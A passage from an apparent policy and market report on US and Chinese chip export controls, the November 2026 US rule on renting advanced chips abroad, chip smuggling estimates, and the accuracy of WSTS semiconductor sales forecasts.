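- **Output in 2027.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stockpile in 2026. If its output of chips with HBM then falls to what CXMT can support, the HBM controls are working. If CXMT's yield rises well above 25% ahead of schedule, the argument that pressure speeds up substitution looks much better.
- **Progress with and without restricted tools.** All parts of the Chinese industry have the same protected market, but the US doesn't restrict most of the tools for bonding finished chips together. If China advances quickly in bonding and slowly in lithography, the equipment controls are the likely reason. Early signs point this way. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.
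- **What buyers choose.** If Chinese developers could buy H200s freely and still ordered Ascends, Huawei would no longer depend on protection. In the past they clearly preferred foreign chips. Over 90% of the 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* were trained on Western hardware. Beijing's own limits on H200 purchases have so far prevented a fair test.

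### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest means of pressure is its control of raw materials. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of these 17 metals go into powerful magnets for electric cars, missiles and factory machines. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, used in radio and power chips, and much of its germanium, used in fiber optics and infrared sensors. AI processors are mostly silicon, so a cutoff would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers sooner than Nvidia.

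| Announced | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licenses for exports of seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

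China announced the gallium ban one day after the US restricted HBM. The October 2025 measures went further and copied the approach of the American foreign direct product rule by covering goods that other countries made with Chinese materials. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the October measures and the gallium ban, and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

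This pressure has had a limited influence on American chip policy. Patel and colleagues report that Lutnick linked the 2025 resumption of Nvidia's sales to China with the resumption of Chinese rare-earth shipments. In trade talks, Beijing also asked for looser controls on HBM, which Huawei needed more than it needed Nvidia's H20, but the United States kept those controls.

In November 2026, China extended both suspensions for only two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who called the second extension a sign of "continued goodwill". Global Rift treats the short extension of the rare-earth suspension as a reminder that Beijing can bring the controls back. Both readings are plausible. China announced the second extension on November 24, shortly after the US restricted Chinese companies' use of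 advanced chips abroad, so it evidently preferred not to retaliate immediately by restricting gallium exports.

Using this power also has a downside for China, because each cutoff gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, just as the American controls gave China a reason to pay for its own chips. New refineries take years to build, so the threat will probably be more effective in the next few years than later.

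### China's restrictions on foreign chips

China also limits which chips its own companies may buy. Besides discouraging H20 purchases and requiring import licenses for the H200, authorities reportedly told state-funded data centers in November 2025 to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Beijing was still pushing companies to replace Nvidia's products. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March after Chinese regulators approved orders, but that Beijing let few of the chips in before August.

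McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the better H200, but Beijing accepted only small numbers of them while Huawei couldn't meet demand. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell. But turning away tens of thousands of useful chips during a shortage is a damaging way to bargain, so Beijing probably refused them in large part to protect Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

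## The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Turning away H200s hurt China less than it might have, because Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in data centers abroad. Neither American export licenses nor Chinese import licenses covered these rentals. On November 19, 2026, BIS published a rule that brought large rentals under export control.

### Why controlling shipments did not control use

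Export law applies when goods, software or technology go abroad, and a company that rents a GPU over the internet receives none of these. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore legally rent H100s to a company in Beijing that could not legally buy them.

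For an AI developer, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send them to Beijing in under 15 minutes. The main drawback is that the data center's operator, or a government with power over it, can end the rental.

Some restricted chips also reached China itself in breach of US law, a practice usually called diversion or smuggling. This is a separate problem from renting because a diverted chip is beyond the reach of American regulators, while a rented one stays in a known building outside China.

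### How many chips were involved

Rented computing leaves no customs record, so most of the evidence comes from individual deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under scrutiny in Washington. That amount would buy about 240,000 chips, at roughly $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. The reports suggest that some of these chips may have gone to China, but they don't include the number that Chinese customers rented.

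In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports and other public evidence of individual cases and had to guess how many cases never became public.

In *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Gigawatts measure electrical power, which the industry also uses to describe the size of data centers. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and a Blackwell needs about 1.8. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run around 1.2 million H100s or 800,000 Blackwells, and somewhat fewer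 after allowing for cooling. Either set of chips would provide at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The public part of their evidence is a comparison of trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

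That ratio shows that many servers take an indirect route, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the customs category includes general-purpose servers, which anyone can legally send to China. Nanos and his co-authors therefore look at prices. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of a machine with eight advanced GPUs and far too high for most ordinary servers. Expensive memory raised the price of all servers in 2026, but probably not by nearly enough to explain such an average.

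Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 GPUs, which need 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or be based on private data. The firm sells this data to subscribers and promotes it in the article, so it has a commercial interest in a striking number that outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues also think the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States, and some of those could be licensed H200s on their way to China.

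The price data make it hard to doubt that diversion was large in 2026, probably hundreds of thousands of chips, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is much less certain. It fits the 2024 estimate only if diversion grew severalfold afterward. Nvidia no longer disputes that diversion happens. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it, but told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

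### What counts as significant computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, when the sender knows they are going to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from certain countries. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The rule does not regulate renting itself.

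A volume is significant if the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. This limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that share work as a unified whole, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the limit.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
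|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 759 |
| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

The 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta are nearly seven times the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model come to 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months, so training it on the largest cluster allowed without a license would have taken about five months. Training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples on that cluster would take almost 13 years at 40% of peak speed.

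The limit therefore rules out training the largest models on rented chips without a license, but allows a good deal of research and smaller-scale training. It also allows a company to run a large model for a modest number of users. Computing power just below the limit could produce at most 375,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model, enough for several thousand people at once. Like the earlier limits on chips, this one will cover smaller systems as chips improve. Two standard racks of Rubin chips already exceed it.

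### Whose headquarters matter

The rule applies to customers with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of more than 20 countries under arms embargo. The group includes Iran, North Korea and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rule also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. It covers indirect access as well, and exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

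The license requirement is the same for data centers anywhere outside the United States, whether in Norway or Thailand. But a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad. This is an odd gap in a rule meant to stop remote access, though American authorities can at least inspect the building.

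A data center may also need a license for chips it already has. If it starts renting a significant volume to Chinese companies, the owner or operator must apply, even if someone else exported the chips. Morrison Foerster says that putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

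The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review rental applications case by case. As written, this is more lenient than the policy BIS adopted in January 2026 for sales, under which a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on how often BIS approves rentals.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No license is needed for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online store displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat as advanced models.

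This exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's original owner, and Alibaba, which use many GPUs to make recommendations. It is also hard to enforce, because the same GPU can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. A data center's operator therefore has to know what its customers are running as well as who they are, but many cloud companies promise not to monitor what their customers run.

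### Licenses for five countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others to the list. Companies headquartered in the United States or with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one.

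BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible penalties, including restrictions on imports from those countries and stricter export licensing. This gives the five governments a reason to police data centers themselves, which may be more effective than enforcement by American officials in Washington.

### New presumptions for foundries

The rule also addresses Chinese companies that design their own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. A foundry can see a chip's layout but may not know who will use the chip. Huawei's 2.9 million dies from TSMC showed how large this problem can be.

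The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data center chip. The presumption did not apply if BIS had approved or authorized the chip's designer. Otherwise, a company could rebut it by showing, for example, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

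The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which exports of advanced chips require a license. Its stated purpose is to let the US government oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. As a side effect, an honest designer in Singapore or Brazil with no Chinese connection may have more trouble getting a chip made at TSMC.

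### The deadlines

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 19, 2026 | A 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way ends |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already rented significant volumes to covered companies must have a license to continue |

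Data centers that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier rentals "contestable". Operators signed the contracts when BIS had stated in published opinions that cloud computing was outside its rules, so they can reasonably complain about being punished for them, but they have less reason to complain about having to stop the rentals.

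### How it differs from the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office. The earlier rule would have let eighteen close allies and partners buy chips freely, allowed almost no sales to countries under an arms embargo, and set national limits for most others. After protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

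| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | License requirement worldwide, with exceptions | Five new countries, plus those that already needed licenses |
| Limit on quantity | About 790 million TPP for most countries through 2027, or 50,000 H100s | No national limit |
| Main concern | Where the computing power is | Who uses it |
| Weights of advanced models | License for some exports | No such requirement |
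| Status | Never enforced | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent by limiting how much most countries could have. It would also have restricted countries such as India and Poland, where few people saw much risk of diversion. The new rule targets Chinese use more directly and leaves most buyers alone, but it requires regulators to find out who is using thousands of data centers, which is harder than counting chips by country.

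### First effects and the Senate hearing

Suppliers reacted within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had reportedly paused loans for such projects. If these reports are accurate, the rule was already reducing the supply of rentable chips before BIS had decided many applications. Some of this is probably temporary, since companies tend to pause business that a new rule might affect until their lawyers have read it.

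On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said the government also had to explain why it had let Nvidia put national security at risk.

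Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end users was a real problem. His answer fairly describes Nvidia's position and explains why the rule puts obligations on data centers.

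Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology that helps identify chips and check where they are, and said some customers and countries might not accept it. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Lutnick may face awkward questions about the rule's origin, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, so the statement suggests that the push came from outside the Commerce Department, whose officials had been speeding up H200 approvals.

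### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis by letting BIS apply export controls to remote use that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which went to the Banking Committee.

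FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a license for remote access. The November rule is meant to avoid this problem by regulating the chips rather than remote access to them. That reasoning is strongest for new exports and looks weaker when a data center that has owned its chips for years takes on a Chinese customer, because no chip moves. A data center challenging the rule in court would probably start there, and could quote the act's supporters on BIS's lack of authority.

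A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors include Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes his Democratic co-sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, on adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy".

Three other bills were closer to becoming law in early December:

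- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. BIS already presumes denial for these chips, so the main effect would be to stop the president from changing that policy.
- **The Chip Security Act** concerns mechanisms in chips or servers that help detect smuggling. A draft in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that these would also let the United States relax some controls and approve larger shipments to its partners.
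- **The MATCH Act** would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to do the same.

Congressional leaders planned to attach all three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described the plan in July. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. By December 8, the House's text included the three bills, and Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Beijing had denounced the proposals in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

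### Enforcement, allies and lost business

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether BIS can enforce the new rule. In 2025 the agency had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. It now has to process licenses for five more countries and judge whether a rented cluster is being used to recommend videos or to train a model. Supporters can answer that much of the work falls on private companies with a lot to lose. A bank that won't lend to a data center with Chinese tenants enforces the rule at no cost to BIS. Private enforcement works better against renting than against smuggling, because a data center operator has a building and a reputation to protect. If renting becomes harder, some of the demand may shift to smuggled chips, which would be worse for the United States.

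The treatment of allies is harder to defend. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Singapore is a close military partner. Both now need American approval for chips that an American company can install there without a license. They could reasonably see this as protection for American cloud companies. The trade data support including Malaysia and Indonesia, but the public case for including Brazil is much weaker. The administration's best reply is that the rule leaves unrestricted more than 100 countries that the Diffusion Rule would have restricted, and that licenses are available. Whether that satisfies the five governments will depend on how quickly BIS issues licenses.

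The cost to Nvidia looks manageable, because even the $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 was about a tenth of its data center revenue in a single quarter, and other customers were waiting for chips. Data center owners in Malaysia and Singapore, who borrowed money to serve Chinese tenants, have much more to lose.

There is also a strategic argument for allowing rentals. Huang's argument that sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software applies equally to rentals, and Washington can cut off a rented chip in a crisis, but not one in Beijing. By this reasoning, renting was a better compromise than selling H200s. But the United States can't take back a model that a Chinese company has already trained on rented chips and copied home.

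## The WSTS forecast for 2026

Governments that restrict or subsidize chips are also making assumptions about future demand, which has been very hard to forecast even one year ahead. WSTS forecast 2026 chip sales of $975 billion in December 2025 and $1,803 billion a year later. Most of the difference comes from a rise in memory prices that no published forecast had included.

### How WSTS makes the forecast

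Each member company sends WSTS its view of the market over the next four years, according to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation* (2025). WSTS combines these views statistically. The members' market researchers then adjust the result and agree on a consensus at their May and November meetings. A few weeks later, WSTS publishes the headline figures, which include estimates for companies that aren't members.

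The advantage of this method is that members know their customers' orders, the state of their contracts and which products are coming. But when buyers over-order in a shortage, every member's order book grows at the same time, so averaging the members' views doesn't remove the error. A consensus also tends to drop extreme views, including those that turn out to be right. The public version gives one number per product with no range, so an outsider can't tell whether the members considered $1.2 trillion unlikely or never discussed it.

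WSTS updates the forecast in February and August by replacing its figure for the latest quarter with actual sales and keeping the growth rates it had assumed for later quarters. For example, if it had forecast sales of 100, 110 and 121 for three quarters and the first came in at 105, the other two would become 115.5 and about 127. The update doesn't reflect changes in the outlook for later growth, and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) warns readers not to treat it as a new forecast.

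### The revisions and the error

The table's first row comes from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) and the second from its *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). EconoTimes reported the December 2026 figures. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Published | 2026 total | Growth in 2026 | Memory in 2026 | Logic in 2026 | 2027 total |
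|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 975 | +26% | 295 | 391 | – |
| June 2026 | 1,511 | +90% | 804 | 411 | 1,914 |
| August 2026 (formula) | 1,655 | +108% | about 925 | – | about 2,100 |
| December 2026 | 1,803 | +127% | 1,023 | 465 | 2,599 |

Other forecasts were also too low. TechInsights' *CPL Biweekly Update* (2026) reports that the firm raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 26% to 67% in one quarter. Gartner raised its total from $1.32 trillion in April to $1.56 trillion in August, when it added $204 billion to its memory figure (Gartner, 2026). In September, Tsai's *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (2026) forecast growth of 109%. All of these forecasts were below what WSTS expected by December, so WSTS's consensus method probably wasn't the main problem.

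The usual measure of a miss is the percentage error:

Percentage error = (forecast − outcome) ÷ outcome × 100

WSTS won't have full data for 2026 until early 2027, so the best available measure of the outcome is its December 2026 estimate. The December 2025 forecast was 46% below that estimate, the June forecast was 16% below and the August update was 8% below. The December 2025 forecast of 26.3% growth was 100 percentage points too low.

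The error in the WSTS forecast for 2026 came mostly from the growth rate it assumed, rather than from its estimate of 2025 sales. In December 2025, WSTS expected 2025 sales of $772 billion, but the actual total was $796 billion. Applying the same growth rate to the actual total gives $1,005 billion for 2026, which reduces the $828 billion error by only $30 billion.

Memory chips account for $728 billion of the forecast error, or 88%. Logic accounts for $74 billion and everything else for $26 billion. Excluding memory chips, WSTS forecast $681 billion and now expects $780 billion, an error of −13%, which is poor but not unusual.

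The December 2026 estimate could still change. WSTS had three quarters of actual results when it made the estimate, but it had the same amount of data for its December 2025 estimate, which was still 3% too low for that year. The same error this time would put 2026 at about $1.86 trillion.

### The memory price rise

WSTS expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026. That $793 billion increase is 79% of the market's expected growth of $1,008 billion, and logic accounts for another 16%. Even without memory, sales would grow 38%, about as much as the whole market grew in 2000.

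By a rough calculation, higher prices account for most of the rise in memory revenue that Gartner forecast in April. Gartner expected revenue to grow from $216 billion to $633 billion, a factor of 2.9. It expected the price of DRAM to rise 125% and the price of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, to rise 234%. Prokerala's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026) gives Gartner's August growth rates for the two products, which imply that DRAM brought in about 73% of memory revenue in 2025. Weighted by these revenue shares, the average price rises by a factor of about 2.5. Dividing revenue growth by price growth gives an increase in quantity of only about 15%.

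If the quantity in WSTS's December figures also rose 15%, the average price would have risen about 3.9 times. At 2025 prices, 2026 memory sales would be about $265 billion and the whole market about $1,045 billion, 7% more than WSTS forecast in December 2025. So the forecast was fairly close on the quantity of chips but far off on memory prices. This estimate is rough because Gartner may have changed its view of quantities after April, and because part of the rise in the average price comes from a shift to HBM, which costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM.

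The demand came from data centers. IDC (2026) expected the four biggest builders to increase their capital spending by 70% in 2026, to about $600 billion. Supply of ordinary DRAM couldn't keep up, partly because memory makers moved production lines to HBM, which reduced the total number of bits the industry could make.

A small shortage can raise the price of memory a great deal because a phone or server can't work without it. Suppose that a 10% higher price reduces the amount buyers want by about 2%, which economists call a price elasticity of 0.2. If supply is a fraction s below what buyers would want at the old price, the price has to rise until enough of them give up:

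New price ÷ old price = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ 0.2)

With a shortage of 15%, the price rises to 2.25 times its original level, which happens to match Gartner's April forecast for DRAM. With a shortage of 25%, it rises to 4.2 times. The elasticity is assumed, but the example shows why forecasts of memory revenue changed so much within months. An error of ten percentage points in the estimated shortage changes the forecast price by almost a factor of two.

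Buyers outside AI went without enough memory. Intel expected its revenue to fall 11% in the first quarter of 2026 because PC makers couldn't get enough of it, and Qualcomm and MediaTek gave the same reason for weak sales of phone chips (Manners, 2026, *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year*). These companies' chips count as logic or microprocessors, so the shortage held back some of the non-memory market while it inflated the memory market.

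NAND prices rose even more than DRAM prices. Data centers' need for storage is a likelier cause of that rise than the shift to HBM, since HBM is made of DRAM. In April, Gartner expected no real relief on prices until late 2027. In August, it still expected tight supply in 2027, despite new factories.

### Experts and statistical models one quarter ahead

WSTS describes its forecasts as constantly "in the top ranks" for accuracy. The most careful outside test is *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024), by two statisticians at TU Dortmund University, one of whom also worked at the chipmaker Infineon. It compares WSTS forecasts with statistical and machine learning models in 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023. That period included 11 expert forecasts and 12 updates by formula.

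Each model used only the past monthly sales of the category it was forecasting. The models ranged from simple exponential smoothing, which is a weighted average of past sales that gives recent months more weight, to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained the models on the data available up to a given month, forecast up to three months ahead and compared the forecasts with actual sales, then moved forward in time and repeated the process.

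In the first comparison, the models forecast a quarter using data up to the end of the previous one. The experts were more accurate on all three measures: the best model's average percentage error was 9% higher than theirs, its average dollar error 17% higher, and its average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, 33% higher. WSTS's formula-based updates did worse. One standard statistical model had an average squared error 66% lower than the updates', though its average percentage error was about the same.

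But the experts meet in the middle of the quarter they are forecasting, when they probably know their own companies' sales for its first month. In the second comparison, the researchers gave the models the whole industry's sales for that month. With that data, the models' lowest average percentage error was 39% below the experts', their lowest dollar error was 28% below, and their lowest squared error was 36% below.

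| Error of the best model compared with WSTS's experts | Models without the first month | Models with the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 9% higher | 39% lower |
| Average error in dollars | 17% higher | 28% lower |
| Average squared error | 33% higher | 36% lower |

Neither comparison is entirely fair. In the first, the experts have information that the models lack. In the second, the models use an industry-wide figure that WSTS publishes only when it releases the forecast, so the experts can't have used it. A model that has data for one of the three months also has less left to predict, which should reduce its squared error by about a third. But the best models' squared error fell by over half, so the extra month must also have helped them predict the other two. The experts' inside knowledge therefore seems useful, but less useful than one month of good data.

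Steinmeister and Pauly also expected experts to have an advantage over models in newer product categories, where there is less historical data to fit models to, but they found no such effect.

The study doesn't test yearly forecasts, let alone forecasts for 2030. A model that extends recent sales can do well over two or three months because conditions change little in that time. The study's data also end in August 2023, when the AI boom had barely begun to show in chip sales.

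### Yearly forecasts since 2020

Semiconductor Intelligence, a consulting firm run by Bill Jewell, keeps the best record of whole-year forecasts. Every year it collects public forecasts made between about November and February, including its own, and awards a virtual prize to the closest. The table draws on its reports, starting with *Semiconductors up 6.5% in 2020, >10% in 2021?* (Jewell, 2021), *Semiconductor Growth Moderating* (Jewell, 2022) and *Bleak Year for Semiconductors* (Jewell, 2023). Figures for 2024 come from *SI predicts 2024 growth of 18%* (2024) and SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 19.1% in 2024*. For 2025, *Fearless Chip & System Forecasts For 2025* (LaPedus, 2025) gives the range, and eeNews Europe's *Future Horizons lifts 2025 forecast for a fragile chip market* gives the two individual forecasts. Manners gives the 2025 outcome and the forecasts for 2026.

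All figures are growth in percent. The "past average" column is a naive forecast that sales will grow at their average yearly rate from 1995 to the last complete year. For 2026, that is (796 ÷ 144)^(1/30) − 1, or 5.9%.

| Year | Range of forecasts | WSTS | Semiconductor Intelligence | Past average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 to 10 | 5.9 | 7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 2021 | 4.1 to 18, mostly 8 to 14 | – | 14 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
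| 2022 | 6 to 15 | 8.8 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | −22 to −3.6 | −4 to −5 | −12 | 5.3 | −8.2 |
| 2024 | under 5 to over 20 | 13.1 | 18 | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| 2025 | 6 to 15 | 11.2 | 6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| 2026 | 9.5 to 30 | 26.3 | 30 | 5.9 | about 127 |

From 2020 to 2025, Semiconductor Intelligence was off by 8.2 percentage points on average and the naive rule by 12.3. TechInsights' *Forecasting the Unforecastable* puts average growth since 2014 at just over 10%, and predicting 10% every year would have been slightly better than the naive rule, with an average error of 11.6 points. In the five years for which the table has a WSTS forecast, WSTS was off by about 6 points on average, compared with 10.5 for the past average. Both forecasters were more accurate than the simple rules, but an average error of 6 to 8 points is large in a market that grew about 10% a year.

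Most of the experts' advantage over the naive rule comes from 2023 and 2024. By early 2023, sales had fallen in every quarter of the previous year, so forecasters expected the annual total to drop. By early 2024, the recovery was visible. The naive rule predicted neither the drop nor the recovery. In 2022, though, its forecast of 5.3% was more accurate than any in the contest, including the winning forecast of 6%.

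The 2020 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, because forecasters made them before they knew about the pandemic. By April some expected a double-digit fall, but the market recovered. Semiconductor Intelligence's February 2020 forecast of 7% growth turned out closer to the actual figure than the 5.5% it published that November.

Winning the contest one year is weak evidence that a forecaster will be accurate the next, because with a dozen or so forecasters, some of them always pessimistic or always optimistic, one will usually be close to the outcome. Future Horizons, whose founder Malcolm Penn has a reputation as an optimist, won in 2021 with a forecast of 18% growth. Objective Analysis won in 2022 with 6%, then was too pessimistic two years in a row, forecasting a 19% fall for 2023 and growth below 5% for 2024. For 2026, Penn expected growth of 12%, or 18% at best, according to DQIndia's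 *Global semiconductor industry could grow 12% (18%) in 2026*.

The contest also leaves out at least one better forecast. *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2026* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TechInsights, a year before the 2025 results, predicted 23% growth for integrated circuits, which make up almost nine-tenths of chip sales, and that they grew about 26%. But in late 2025 TechInsights, too, forecast 26% growth for 2026.

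### Bias around turning points

All the collected forecasts were too low for 2021 and too high for 2022. For 2023, WSTS, Gartner and most of the better-known firms expected too small a fall, though a few expected too large a one. Nearly all the forecasts were too low for 2024, and all were too low for 2025 and 2026.

Even a good forecaster will rarely predict an extreme year, because nobody can foresee every shock, so forecasts can vary less than outcomes without being biased. WSTS's runs of errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias. It was too optimistic for two years in a row as the market turned down, then too pessimistic for three years in a row as it boomed. If forecasters had fully adjusted after each miss, the next error would have been equally likely to go in either direction. The pattern suggests that they adjust too slowly, although seven years is a small sample and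 the forecasters were all responding to the same few events.

In mid-2022, with the market already weakening, WSTS forecast growth of 16.3% for that year and 5.1% for 2023, according to SemiWiki's *The worldwide semiconductor market is expected to increase 16.3 percent in 2022*. Sales actually grew 3.2% in 2022 and fell 8.2% in 2023. Gartner lowered its 2022 growth forecast from 7.4% in July to 4% in November, and its preliminary result was 1.1%, according to Clarke's *Global chip market flat in 2022, Intel slumped*.

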